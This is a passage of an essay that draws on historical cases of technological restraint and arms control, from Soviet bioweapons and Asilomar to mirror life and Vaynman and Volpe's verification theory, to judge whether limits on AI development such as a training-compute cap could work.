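The United States had already renounced biological weapons in 1969. Its incentive to keep them was fairly weak, because it had nuclear weapons to deter attacks, its generals considered germs unreliable, and it didn't want poorer countries to develop a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The Soviet government saw an opportunity. It helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention, signed it, and then greatly expanded its own programme under the cover of a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and prepared smallpox,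 plague and anthrax for use as weapons.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed them. Western governments had strong suspicions but learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only when one of its directors defected in 1989. In 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that it existed.

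The Soviet record weakens the case for relying on informants to expose a secret AI project. If the Soviet programme averaged 20,000 staff over its first fifteen years, it had one decisive disclosure in 300,000 person-years. At that rate, a project with 1,000 people would have about a 0.3 percent chance of exposure each year. Exposure would probably be more likely in most countries today, because the Soviet Union was unusually closed, many employees knew only a small part of the work, and commercial satellites and the internet didn't yet exist.

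Inspections might not have been enough either. After the 1991 war, UN inspectors in Iraq had far greater powers than any treaty provides, and still took four years to get Iraq to admit it had made biological weapons. Their best clue was that Iraq had imported much more bacterial growth medium than its hospitals could use. States began negotiating an inspection system for the convention in 1995, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, saying it would expose commercial and defence secrets without catching cheats.

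### Restraint by scientists

Scientists have sometimes restricted their own work before any treaty required it. In July 1974 leading American biologists asked colleagues to suspend certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms. The following February about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the suspension with rules that required stronger laboratory containment for experiments judged riskier. Some experiments had to use weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside the laboratory, and the rules still prohibited the most dangerous experiments.

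The US government adopted similar guidelines in 1976, started relaxing them in 1978 and exempted most experiments by the early 1980s. The incentive to proceed was very strong because the new method promised to transform biology, and by 1978 the company Genentech was making human insulin with it. But the scientists had asked for only a few months' delay, followed by more expensive precautions. The experiments also turned out to be safer than many had feared, so relaxing the rules was reasonable. This case therefore doesn't show whether the rules would have survived if the work had proved both dangerous and profitable.

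A later dispute concerned gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more infectious or deadly to study them. In October 2014 the US government paused its funding for this work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. The pause affected 21 projects, about half of which later received exemptions, and it ended in December 2017 with a new system of review. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another pause. Researchers wanted publications and better preparation for pandemics, but there was no large market for the results, so the incentive to continue was fairly modest. Even so, the first pause lasted only three years and did not bind private or foreign laboratories.

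Heritable gene editing makes changes to an embryo's DNA that its descendants can inherit. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to try to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Most countries with rules on the subject forbid starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, considers heritable gene editing an economically valuable technology that countries have barely pursued, even though it could make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement to avoid it.

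The incentive may be weaker than Grace suggests. Parents can already avoid most inherited diseases by screening embryos, editing can introduce harmful errors, and any national advantage would take a generation to appear. But the incentive may be growing. In 2025 the American start-up Preventive raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe. Gene editing is also cheap enough that one determined scientist could ignore a nearly universal norm. In this respect it is more like an open-weight AI model than a frontier training run.

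The most recent call for restraint concerns mirror life. Many of the molecules in living things are left- or right-handed, and scientists might eventually build bacteria from the opposite forms. Immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise these bacteria. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had been working towards such organisms, urged others not to create them, which they thought would take at least a decade. Nobody yet depends on mirror bacteria for a living, and chemists can make useful mirror-image molecules without them, so the incentive to build them is about as weak as it will ever be. That makes this the best time to ask for restraint, but success so far is little evidence that the norm would survive a profitable use.

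### Two variables that shape arms agreements

Vaynman and Volpe try to explain why some technologies with civilian uses have been easier to limit than others. Their first variable, distinguishability, is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on the technology's physical appearance, how people develop and deploy it, and how fast they can convert it from one use to the other. The second, integration, is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. States need closer inspection to detect cheating when distinguishability is low, but high integration makes inspection more dangerous because an inspector checking one weapon can learn about many other things.

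A technology falls into what they call a dead zone when its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and it is widely integrated. They give the example of anti-satellite weapons, on which three rounds of talks failed. By the 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, so a ban would have needed inspections. But satellites had become so important to the armed forces that the Reagan administration thought inspections would reveal too much.

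| Technology | Distinguishable? | Widely integrated? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range rockets, from 1970 | Yes | No | Treaties with several kinds of verification |
| Nuclear | No | No | Treaty with intrusive inspections |
| Warships | Yes | Yes | Treaties that states checked through their own intelligence |
| Chemical | No | In industry, not in armed forces | Treaty with intrusive inspections |
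| Biological, from 1953 | No | In industry, not in armed forces | Treaty without inspections |
| Space, from 1970 | No | Yes | Failed talks |

Vaynman and Volpe examine 24 technologies, some in two periods, for a total of 29 cases. By their own assessment, 23 cases strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately and five are neutral. They chose the cases systematically, but they also judged the variables and outcomes themselves, and some of those judgements are debatable. They give chemical and biological weapons identical scores, yet place only biological weapons in the dead zone. So the two variables alone can't explain why the Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors and the Biological Weapons Convention doesn't.

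Quantity may explain part of it. An army has to make and store tonnes of nerve agent, whereas bacteria multiply. With enough nutrients and equipment, a milligram that doubles every half hour becomes a tonne in about fifteen hours (30 doublings). A state can therefore destroy its entire stock of bacteria and still be able to replace it within days or weeks.

The theory also explains whether states can reach an agreement, and in what form, much better than how long the agreement will last. Long-range rockets have the best possible scores, yet New START still expired. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited warships, which everyone could count, but collapsed in 1936 after Japan decided to abandon them. The Biological Weapons Convention has lasted more than fifty years, perhaps partly because a treaty without inspections requires little of its members and rarely produces proof of a violation.

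Vaynman and Volpe expect attempts to control military AI to face "insurmountable challenges" because any sign of military use would be deep inside the software and AI is spreading through both armies and economies. They suggest that states limit the use of such technologies rather than their possession. This approach is poorly suited to a danger that might be irreversible because, as they acknowledge, others can respond only after the damage is done.

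A cap on training compute scores better on the first variable than military AI, because a data centre's size is visible and its computation is at least partly measurable. It scores badly on the second, since the same data centre may serve banks, hospitals and an intelligence agency. Vaynman and Volpe's cases offer little direct evidence on such a cap. They excluded components such as microprocessors because states have little to gain from limiting most of them. But governments would have a great deal to gain from limiting large training runs if they came to believe that those runs could kill everyone.

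### Counting restraint

Maas identifies several conditions that seem to have helped countries or developers hold back on their own: a long, uncertain path with no profitable products along the way, a single institution in charge of the technology, and public aversion. Mirror life meets the first condition well, but AI doesn't, because several competing companies sell each new model and use the money to build the next. Maas considers these conditions absent or weaker for AI, and says it also lacks many of the features that made coordinated weapons bans possible.

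Maas still thinks people underestimate how common restraint has been. Abandoned plans for weapons are less well known than the weapons countries built. For example, Edward Teller, who helped invent the hydrogen bomb, proposed one with a yield of 10 gigatons, about 670,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb, but it was never built. Historians may also assume that a technology was never feasible because nobody built it. Maas has collected about 160 possible cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, but says that many need much more research.

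Some of them probably don't belong on the list, because giving up something of little use takes little restraint. A nuclear-powered aircraft was heavy, expensive and dangerous to its crew, and missiles soon did its job better. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to a preference for petrol cars as more masculine and better for touring, but poor batteries explain it at least as well. A 10-gigaton weapon would have had few targets that smaller bombs couldn't destroy. Grace concedes that nuclear, biological and chemical weapons may also be cases of giving up something of little use.

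Grace's strongest counterexample is a safety rule that held back medical research for decades despite its enormous potential benefit. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium kills about 500,000 people a year. However, most of those deaths occur in poor countries, which limited what companies could earn from a vaccine. Grace also argues that economic pressure to build a machine that would probably destroy its makers should be no stronger than the pressure to build any other useless machine. That is right if the makers believe the machine would probably destroy them, but Soviet leaders knew that plague was dangerous and still thought they could use it.

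Secret violations bias the record in the other direction, making limits look more successful than they were. In 1988, a researcher counting successful arms treaties could have included the Biological Weapons Convention, even though the largest biological weapons programme in history was then at its height. If only one serious violation in three is discovered, the true number is three times the known number, but nobody can check what fraction is discovered. The error is largest for the technologies that are easiest to hide, so the record of biological restraint is less reliable than the record of nuclear restraint. Nuclear arsenals are harder to hide because countries that build them usually test them, and earthquake monitors around the world detect the explosions.

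Neither bias affects every case equally. South Korea and Taiwan wanted nuclear weapons, which were known to work, and had the engineers to build them. They stopped before they succeeded because a more powerful ally discovered the programmes in time to end them and could threaten to withdraw something they needed more. They can't have stopped because they thought the bomb was useless. The United States and China have no more powerful ally that could pressure them in the same way.
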